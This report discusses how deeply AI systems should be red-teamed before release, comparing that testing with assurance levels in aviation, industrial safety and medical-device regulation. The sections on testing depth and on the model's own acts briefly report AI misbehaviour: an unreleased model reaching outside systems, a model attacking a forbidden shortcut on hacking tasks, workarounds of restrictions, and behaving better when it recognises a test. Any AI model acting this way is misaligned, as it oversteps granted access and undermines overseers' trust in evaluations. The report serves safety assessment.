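# How Much Adversarial Testing an AI Deployment Needs Before Release

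## Adversarial testing and the release decision

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make an AI system fail or misbehave. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red teams" to play the Soviet Union. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every model the same fixed list of prompts. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, says the main difference is that red teamers adapt, pursuing a line of attack when it starts to work.

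The developer fixes some of the flaws that the testers find, tests again, and eventually stops. It can then release the system, hold it back, or release it with restrictions, as OpenAI did with a voice-synthesis tool after small trials pointed to a high risk of misuse. The developer usually makes this decision itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal testing. A model can evidently do harm before it is released. The advisory group and the leadership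 still made the decision a few weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, is one of the fuller public records of adversarial testing.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the attackers were handpicked experts, crowds from online work platforms or public events, or language models that people had set up to attack. Costs vary with the type of attacker, and Ofcom collected the few figures that firms had disclosed by 2024. OpenAI had 50 domain experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour, a total of 500 to 2,000 hours and at most $200,000 in fees. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to gather nearly 40,000 prompts. A developer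 can also pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they find.

Testing programs operate on a different scale. OpenAI estimated that one portion of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on a specialised chip). The figure covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth. Microsoft's red team divides the work in much the same way. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the number of products had made purely manual testing impractical, but they still call the human element crucial. Automation also blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. A program that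 replays stored attacks is closer to a benchmark, regardless of how much computing it uses.

Results can also differ widely depending on whether testers attack the bare model, which has only the refusals it learned in training, or the deployed system, which adds safeguards such as classifiers that detect and block harmful requests. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, the bare GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 5.8%. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low score is unsurprising. Sol was already in public use behind additional safeguards, and the 5.8% does not measure how often the public product would have complied with these prompts.

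Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also show how much safeguards can change what a deployed model does. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added in Fable. For the previous pair, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers pass hacking requests to that older model. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the separate safeguards. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the distinction is sound, because a jailbreak (an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) may defeat one layer and be stopped by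 the next.

Testing the whole system is therefore more relevant to the release decision, though testing the bare model still shows what protection would remain if the outer layers failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that attacks on a model alone may not work on the product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will probably miss flaws that real attackers use.

### The parts of testing depth

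Testing depth means how hard the testers try to make the system fail. It has five parts: the total time they spend (measured in person-hours or compute), their skill, their access to the system, the variety of what they try, and their independence from the developer. Hours are the easiest part to report but a poor guide to depth on their own.

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty that it said "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing," according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. Expert testing of GPT-4 took a similar number of hours, but the work was different. The GPT-4 testers applied their knowledge of particular subjects, while the bounty hunters looked for one kind of flaw in one set of defences.

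The testers' skill and how the hours are divided among them can matter even more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding one took 10 minutes of expert effort for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A developer buying 1,000 hours of testing for the later system could hire 1,000 people for an hour each or 25 experts for 40 hours each. Working alone, the one-hour testers would very probably all miss the jailbreak, especially as AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Each of the 25 experts would have time to find it several times over.

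Testers find jailbreaks faster when they have more access to the system. OpenAI let its internal red team read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers) and the company's internal safeguard policies. The team found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside firms had "grey-box" access, a partial view that included which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Access may explain part of the difference, but the criteria, methods and available computing power may also contribute.

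Testing becomes less varied when testers are in a hurry. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some crowd testers kept returning to the same risk because it easily produced harmful answers, and harder risks may have gone untested. Coverage, the share of relevant inputs, hazards or behaviours that a test has exercised, can stay low even as the number of attacks rises.

The wording of testers' instructions changes what they find, so two tests with the same number of attacks can give different results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, using the same attacking program and varying only the instructions. For psychological harms, 20.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named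 the broad domain, 16.0% when they named a narrower area and 22.7% when they named one specific harm. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but this comparison is weaker because it rests on five templates that also differed in other ways.

Independence depends on who chooses the testers, who pays them and who judges the result. The four firms that tested Astra have worked with OpenAI over several launches, so they know its policies and have had time to improve their methods, but this long relationship probably makes them somewhat less independent. AISI's staff answer to a government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that they had coaxed hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A test should also be independent of the training that preceded it, because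 a model may have learned to resist the specific attacks used in training. For this reason OpenAI drew half of its fixed hostile prompts from an attacking program that had supplied no training data.

### Accident, misuse and the model's own acts

A deployed system can do harm by accident, when it gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, or through deliberate misuse, when someone tries to get its help with a crime. A system that can take actions may also take harmful ones that nobody asked for. A model that refuses every request for help with a crime may still give a patient the wrong dose or delete files that its user wanted to keep.

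Testers looking for accidental failures should resemble the public. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team plays harmless users as well as attackers for this reason. The developer needs to know the failure rate in normal use, which hard test cases do not measure. OpenAI checked Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and warned readers to expect much higher error rates there than in everyday traffic.

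Testing for misuse should search for the worst case. An attacker who fails can try again, so the average result of a single attempt understates the danger. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in adversarial testing, ran 1,810 curated attacks against Astra while it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

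Testing whether a model will take harmful actions on its own does not require an attacker. The tester gives the model a realistic task with an opportunity to overstep, and observes what it does. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible, with a forbidden shortcut available. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in other settings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in use.

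### Stakes and residual risk

The stakes of a deployment are the harm a failure in use would cause. They depend on severity (how bad one failure is), reach (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can undo the harm. The same model can have different stakes in different uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records, where a mistake can do far more damage.

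Severity has to be measured against what would have happened anyway. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks used in hacking first considers how much a technique adds to the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest grade, whatever the model produced. The scale then considers how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. Availability affects how widely a jailbreak could be used, because many attackers can use one published method.

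Some releases, like some harms, cannot be reversed. A company that hosts its model can patch a flaw or withdraw the product. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot patch or withdraw the copies already in circulation, and AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse certain requests.

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after testing and after the developer has fixed the flaws found. In its simplest form it is a product:

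R = N × p × H

N is the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the system could fail over some period, p is the chance of failure on each occasion, and H is the average harm per failure. A developer would calculate this separately for accidents, misuse and the model's own acts, then add the results. Even a small p can mean many failures when N is large. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a kind of incident in which its model worked around restrictions had occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just below that would produce close to a thousand incidents in ten million completions.

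Testing and the repairs that follow mainly lower p, the chance of failure. The deployer can also lower N by admitting fewer users, or H by limiting what the system may do. The formula is less accurate for misuse because it holds p constant. Once a universal jailbreak circulates, the chance of failure jumps for everyone who has it, and many failures happen at once.

### One model in three deployments

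This example compares three deployments of the same model. A shop uses it as a customer-service assistant that answers questions about orders and can grant small refunds. A hospital uses it as a medication adviser that suggests doses to doctors and nurses and warns them about drug interactions. A technology company offers it to the public as an agent that has strong skills in biology and hacking, can run code, and can work unattended for hours. The figures below are invented, and they express all harm in money only to keep the arithmetic simple.

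| | Shop assistant | Medication adviser | Public agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious failure | Wrong refund or false promise | Harmful dose | Help with a biological or large cyber attack |
| Who bears it | One customer or the shop | One patient | Possibly millions, most of them not users |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, cheaply | Sometimes | Mostly not |
| Exposure per year (N) | 1,000,000 conversations | 100,000 queries | 1,000 serious attempts at misuse |
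| Average harm per failure (H) | $20 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm per year if p is 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $5 million | $10 billion |
| p that would bring expected harm down to $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 500 million |

The first question is how deeply to test. A few days of trials might be enough for the shop but would be reckless for the hospital, even though both use the same model. The two need not be held to the same $20,000 figure, because a medication adviser also prevents errors that tired staff would have made, but its testers have more to establish.

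If the hospital's testers put 5,000 queries to the adviser and see no harmful dose, the true rate of harmful doses could still be many times higher than 1 in 250,000, and the hospital needs to know how much higher it could be.

The public agent raises a third question, which is when testing cannot settle the release decision at all. Nobody can stage 500 million serious attempts at misuse. If the stakes are anywhere near those in the table, the company has to justify release with something besides the record of failed attacks, or change the deployment until a feasible test would be enough.

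## Software assurance levels in aviation and industry

A hospital's medication adviser needs deeper testing than a shop's assistant, but the hospital cannot tell from a calculation of expected harm which checks to carry out. Aviation has a written standard for this, DO-178C, which regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada use when they approve software for commercial aircraft. It has five assurance levels, which set how rigorous the evidence for a system must be. The worse the harm that a software failure could do, the higher the level and the more the developer must show.

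### From hazard rating to checklist

Engineers start with the aircraft as a whole, work out how each system could fail, and rate the worst effect on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. A catastrophic failure may cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure may seriously injure or kill some passengers, or leave the crew struggling to fly. A major failure reduces the safety margin or adds significantly to the crew's workload, and a minor failure might cause a routine change of flight plan. The rating determines the software's assurance level.

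| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
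| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, such as having a test for every requirement. An independent check is done by someone other than the author of the work. Level C has more than twice as many objectives as level D. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but many more of them need an independent check, and the tests must exercise the code's logic more thoroughly.

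*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how engineers measure this. The NASA tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, which set the same three degrees of code coverage. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, which list what the software should do. They then run the tests and record which parts of the code ran. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Engineers should not write the tests from the code, because such tests cannot reveal that a programmer forgot a requirement.

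An invented example shows what the three degrees of coverage involve. After landing, an aircraft raises its spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift. Suppose the software should raise them if the wheels carry weight and the throttle is at idle, or if the pilot pulls a lever. Engineers call the whole rule a decision and each of its three parts a condition.

One test in which the spoilers go up is enough to run the statement that raises them. Two tests, one on the runway with the throttle at idle and one in the air with the throttle open, make the decision come out both ways. If a programmer typed "or" where the rule has "and", the program would still pass both tests, but it would raise the spoilers in mid-air whenever the pilot closed the throttle.

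Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Four tests are enough in this example.

| Test | Weight on wheels | Throttle at idle | Lever pulled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers up |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Spoilers down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Spoilers down |
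| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the lever. In each pair, the two tests give different results. The program with the typing error fails test 2.

Testing every combination would take eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition. MC/DC generally needs a minimum of one more test than the number of conditions. For a decision with 36 independent conditions, that minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of the 20,256 logical expressions in the software of five level A units from two aircraft models, more than 80% had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

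MC/DC is therefore a compromise between thoroughness and cost, though still an expensive one. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. In return, level A developers have a stopping rule, because they know in advance how much testing of the code's logic will count as enough. A team attacking a language model has no equivalent figure.

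### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and railways, carmakers and others have their own versions. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical failure target. The targets apply to a complete safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. In that example, the target covers the pressure sensor, the computer and its software, and the valve.

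The standard has two scales. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the target is the chance that it fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Occasional use: chance of failure per call | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
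| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the SIL based on how much protection the plant needs. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once in ten years, and the plant's owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. Unlike the DO-178C level, which depends on severity alone, this calculation uses both exposure and severity, much like the formula R = N × p × H.

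Aviation also has numerical targets, but they apply to aircraft systems, not the software inside them. A major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware because they can measure how quickly parts wear out, and because two sensors that fail independently will seldom fail in the same hour.

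Software does not wear out. A faulty line of code gives the same wrong answer every time the triggering conditions occur, and in every copy, so a second computer running the same program offers no protection against it. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the usual statistical approaches to quality assurance work well for physical devices but "do not apply to software." DO-178C accordingly assigns no failure probability to any of its levels. Meeting all 71 objectives for level A shows that a developer did the required work, but not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, a rate that no feasible test could confirm.

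IEC 61508 makes a similar separation despite its table of targets. Engineers calculate a failure rate for the hardware, but for the software they follow lists of recommended techniques that become stricter at higher levels. For example, the standard "highly" recommends MC/DC at SIL 4. An AI developer that borrowed either scheme would learn what work to do before release but would still have no value for p, the chance of failure in the residual risk formula.

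### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every later step in DO-178C depends on the hazard rating, so a rating that is too low weakens them all. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

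According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing classified the hazard of an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface directly. It did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots on the accident flights faced all of these together and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

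Hampton and Daniels (2021) explain in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* that the "major" rating set a target of one failure in 100,000 flight hours, which a single device can usually meet, and called for level C software. Boeing did not have to analyse in detail the effects of an individual component failing, such as the sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would not have joined the software audits directly for a level C project by an established supplier. There had been an early warning in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the outcome catastrophic.

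Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and that its rating stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that covered only high speeds.

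Boeing's analysis also relied on the small chance that the aircraft would be flying outside its normal conditions. JATR found that Boeing had combined a 1-in-1,000 chance of this with the chance of an MCAS failure to meet the 1-in-10-million target for a hazardous condition, so a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 was enough. JATR said that this was not standard industry practice. *Correctness by Construction* (Ladkin, 2020), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the US Transportation Department's Inspector General as saying that the small chance of being outside normal conditions lowered the rating itself, from hazardous to major. The accounts differ on where Boeing used this probability, but in both it eased the requirements on a function that one bad sensor could trigger.

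More thorough testing of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes. In the same exchange, *Correctness by Construction* (Daniels, 2020) points out that the software met its requirements, and that the requirements were wrong. Boeing's eventual corrections fit this view. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and activates only once per event. A higher hazard rating might still have helped, because Boeing would have had to analyse the failure of a single sensor before the aircraft flew.

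Somebody has to challenge a low rating, and the FAA was poorly placed to do so. It had delegated much of the certification to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of 45 oversaw that unit. The office first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later passed them to Boeing's unit. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also had the impression that Boeing's hazard assessments recorded a design already chosen, when they should have shaped it. According to HSToday, the Inspector General later found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

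The FAA also lacked information that Boeing held. Hampton and Daniels report that the US Justice Department fined Boeing $243.6 million in January 2021 for misleading the FAA. Assurance levels for AI would face the same difficulty, since AI developers usually rate their own models and hold most of the evidence.

### Levels for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an audit at any level, including the highest, could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

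| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
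| AAL-2 | At least several months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal safety communications | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring systems; collusion among several parties; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
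| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The auditors' methods change along with their access. At AAL-1 they run their own tests for dangerous abilities and do limited red teaming. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, red-team the system much more extensively, look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in public use. At AAL-3 they monitor models and computing use continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 calls for several independent teams, some of which would take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and for red teamers who would attack the verification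 system itself.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that the company had followed its own release procedure. The AAL-2 conclusion covers the company's conduct as well as the model's behaviour, which matters to anyone relying on the company's account of its tests. An AAL-2 audit is expensive, and even an AAL-1 audit would cost more than OpenAI paid its expert testers for GPT-4, although Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose and very uncertain.

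In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the system changes significantly. Such a rule would have required a new review of MCAS when Boeing extended it to low speeds.

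The proposal offers little in place of DO-178C's first step, which sets the level according to the hazard. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest higher levels for more worrying risks and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners, but mostly don't specify which systems need which level. The shop, the hospital and the technology company in the earlier example all use the same model, so one audit of its developer would give all three the same assurance.

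### The case for borrowing levels

A regulator could try to supply the missing step by rating each model's worst failure, as aircraft engineers do, and attaching a list of checks to each rating. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Developers can rank the possible failures beforehand.
2. A specification exists for testers to work from.
3. More rigorous checking leads to fewer failures in use.
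4. Each system has one use, and that use determines its level.

Aircraft engineers can rank failures because they know what each system is for, but Boeing still misjudged a function with a single purpose. A general-purpose model has no list of functions, and its developer may learn of some abilities only after release. However, the rating requires only an estimate of the worst outcome, which a developer can make without foreseeing every route to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions of a model without safeguards to estimate the maximum risk. If such a version gives an attacker no useful help with a biological weapon, a jailbreak of the finished product should not give any either, provided the testers drew out everything the model could do. This works only for dangers the testers thought to look for. A regulator could place a model in the top level whenever other dangers seemed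 possible, but most powerful models would then qualify, and the levels would no longer help decide which ones needed more testing.

DO-178C relies on a finite list of requirements, each of which an engineer can check. An instruction to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests cannot be checked this way, because people disagree about which requests are dangerous and nobody can list them all. Measuring code coverage would not solve this problem. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and a single prompt exercises nearly all of it, so testers could reach almost full coverage in seconds and learn almost nothing about the billions of learned numbers that determine the answers.

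Developers can still write exact requirements for the ordinary software around a model. The shop could add code that blocks any refund above $50, whatever the model proposes, and test that code as rigorously as flight software. The hospital could do the same with a table of maximum doses. This approach works well when a harmful action has to pass through a control that engineers can specify. It works much less well when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because no simple rule separates dangerous answers from harmless ones.

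Aviation offers some evidence that rigorous checking works. Daniels wrote in 2020 that software failing to meet its requirements had never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service. Ladkin replied that it could well have done so on a Malaysian flight in 2005 and two Qantas flights in 2008, and that luck and piloting skill had saved all three. The record also doesn't show how much of aviation's safety comes from assurance levels rather than from backup systems, trained crews and cautious design.

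The link between extra testing and fewer failures is more doubtful for AI models. Testing reduces failures only if the developer can repair what the testers find, and retraining a model to fix one behaviour may disturb another. Evaluation awareness may also distort a model's test results, which does not happen with flight software. A defender of assurance levels can answer that a regulator needs only good reason to expect improvement, without knowing its size. The British AI Security Institute's results give this some support, because its experts took far longer to break the later of two systems. But the institute measured how well the safeguards resisted attack, not how much of the improvement came from testing.

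A flight-control program can have a single assurance level because it does a fixed job on a particular type of aircraft. Engineers have to reconsider its safety if they move it to another type. JATR criticised Boeing for reusing parts of the previous 737's safety analysis without sufficient evaluation. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses at once. If its level is based on the most dangerous use, the shop would have to run checks that only the public agent needs, but if it is based on a typical use, the hospital would run too few.

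The natural solution is to give each deployment its own level, much as medical regulators class a device by its intended use. The shop and the hospital could then rely on the same audit of the developer, and each could add its own checks. This works as long as the organisation deploying the model can hold it to the stated use, as the shop can by giving its assistant access only to order records and small refunds. The company offering the public agent can't do this, because an attacker will ignore the stated use. The agent's level would have to reflect the worst that anyone could do with it and how strong an attacker its safeguards must withstand.

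## Medical device classes and intended use

Medical regulators decide how much evidence a product needs partly based on what its maker intends it to do. Software that analyses pictures of the retina is a medical device if it is meant to detect eye disease, but not if it is meant to control entry to a building, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

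### Classes I, II and III

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by their intended use and the risk they pose. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages. Their makers must follow general rules, such as those on labelling and reporting, but most can start selling without sending the FDA any test results.

Class II includes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. Laboratory tests are often enough, though the FDA wants clinical data for some products. The FDA can also set special controls, such as particular tests, for a type of device.

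Class III is for devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, such as pacemakers, when the rules for the lower classes would not give enough assurance. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

A new kind of device with no predicate starts in class III, even if its risk is low. Its maker can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II through a "De Novo" request. Many AI products may need this route at first because, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, no device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way.

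### Two more gradings for software

Device software also has a safety class under IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining it. The classes run from A to C, and C is the strictest, unlike in aviation's DO-178C, where level A is. To assign a class, the developer assumes that the software will fail and considers what harm could follow, after allowing for protections outside the software, such as separate hardware, an independent program or a clinical procedure. Software belongs in class A if no unacceptable risk remains, in class B if the remaining risk is a minor injury, and in class C if it is death or serious injury.

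The third grading determines what documentation the maker sends to the FDA. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends "Enhanced" documentation if a software flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and "Basic" documentation otherwise. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. The maker must consider foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, and judge the risk as if no safety measures were in place.

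| Grading | What it depends on | What it changes in the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Device class I, II or III | Intended use and risk of the whole device | Whether the maker needs no advance review, a comparison with a predicate, or direct proof of safety and effectiveness |
| IEC 62304 class A, B or C | Harm from a software failure, after outside protections | All classes: tests of the complete software. B adds tests of its parts, alone and together. C adds a detailed design and stricter criteria for each part |
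| Basic or Enhanced documentation | Harm from a software failure, before any protections | Basic: full records of tests on the complete software, with a summary of the rest. Enhanced adds full records of tests on the parts |

The documentation level therefore changes how much of the testing the FDA sees. The agency says the guidance is not meant to recommend how makers should develop or test software. However, a maker who expects a reviewer to read its records will probably test more carefully.

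A device's class does not always match the risk of its software. In one FDA example, a class III sensor implanted in a lung artery could qualify for Basic documentation because the serious risks come from the hardware and the implant procedure. An infusion pump is usually in class II, but the FDA puts its software at the Enhanced documentation level because a wrong flow rate could kill.

The software gradings can also conflict. Suppose a program controls a heated blanket and a separate switch cuts the power before the blanket can burn anyone. The developer could count the switch under IEC 62304 and choose class A, but would have to ignore it when choosing the FDA documentation level. Simons's *Premarket Submissions of Device Software Functions* noted a tension between the FDA's 2021 draft and IEC 62304. The final guidance acknowledges "known differences in categorization" and does not ask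 makers to declare that they meet the whole standard.

### What the FDA wants from a penetration test

None of these gradings sets how long anyone should spend attacking a device. The closest equivalent to adversarial testing in device regulation is penetration testing, in which testers look for security flaws and try to exploit them. In the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, the agency recommends that makers submit a report covering:

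- the testers' independence and technical expertise
- the scope of the test
- its duration
- the methods used
- the results, findings and observations

The FDA sets no minimum duration or number of testers. A maker could report a two-day test, and a reviewer would have to judge whether that was enough for the device. Its recommendations are not binding, although US law imposes some cybersecurity duties on makers of connected devices.

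The guidance is more specific about independence. The maker should say who did the testing and how separate they were from the device's designers, and the FDA notes that some cases may need an outside firm. If an outside firm writes a report, the maker should submit the original, which makes it harder to leave out awkward findings. The maker should also give its own assessment of the findings and its reasons for leaving any flaw unfixed. If it postpones a repair, it should say when the update will arrive and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it.

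A device maker can sometimes leave an ordinary software defect unfixed because it rarely matters. The FDA warns that this reasoning may not work for security flaws, since an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose. It also wants makers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a hospital network. A universal jailbreak creates a similar problem for AI models because a single technique can bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of requests.

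AI developers could adopt this reporting format almost unchanged. Anthropic's statement about the Fable 5 bounty gives its duration and result, but to judge that result, readers would also need to know the scope, the methods, and the testers' skill and independence. More standardized methods would make such reports easier to compare. MDIC, a partnership of US agencies, device makers, clinicians and patients, has published a common approach to penetration testing for medical devices.

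A penetration test would still miss accidents, such as the medication adviser suggesting a harmful dose when a nurse asks an ordinary question, so the manufacturer would need to test for those separately.

### Grading the medication adviser

Suppose a company sells the medication adviser to a hospital. A nurse enters a patient's details, the adviser recommends one dose, and the nurse often has to act on it immediately.

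The company first has to find out whether the adviser is a device at all. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
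4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

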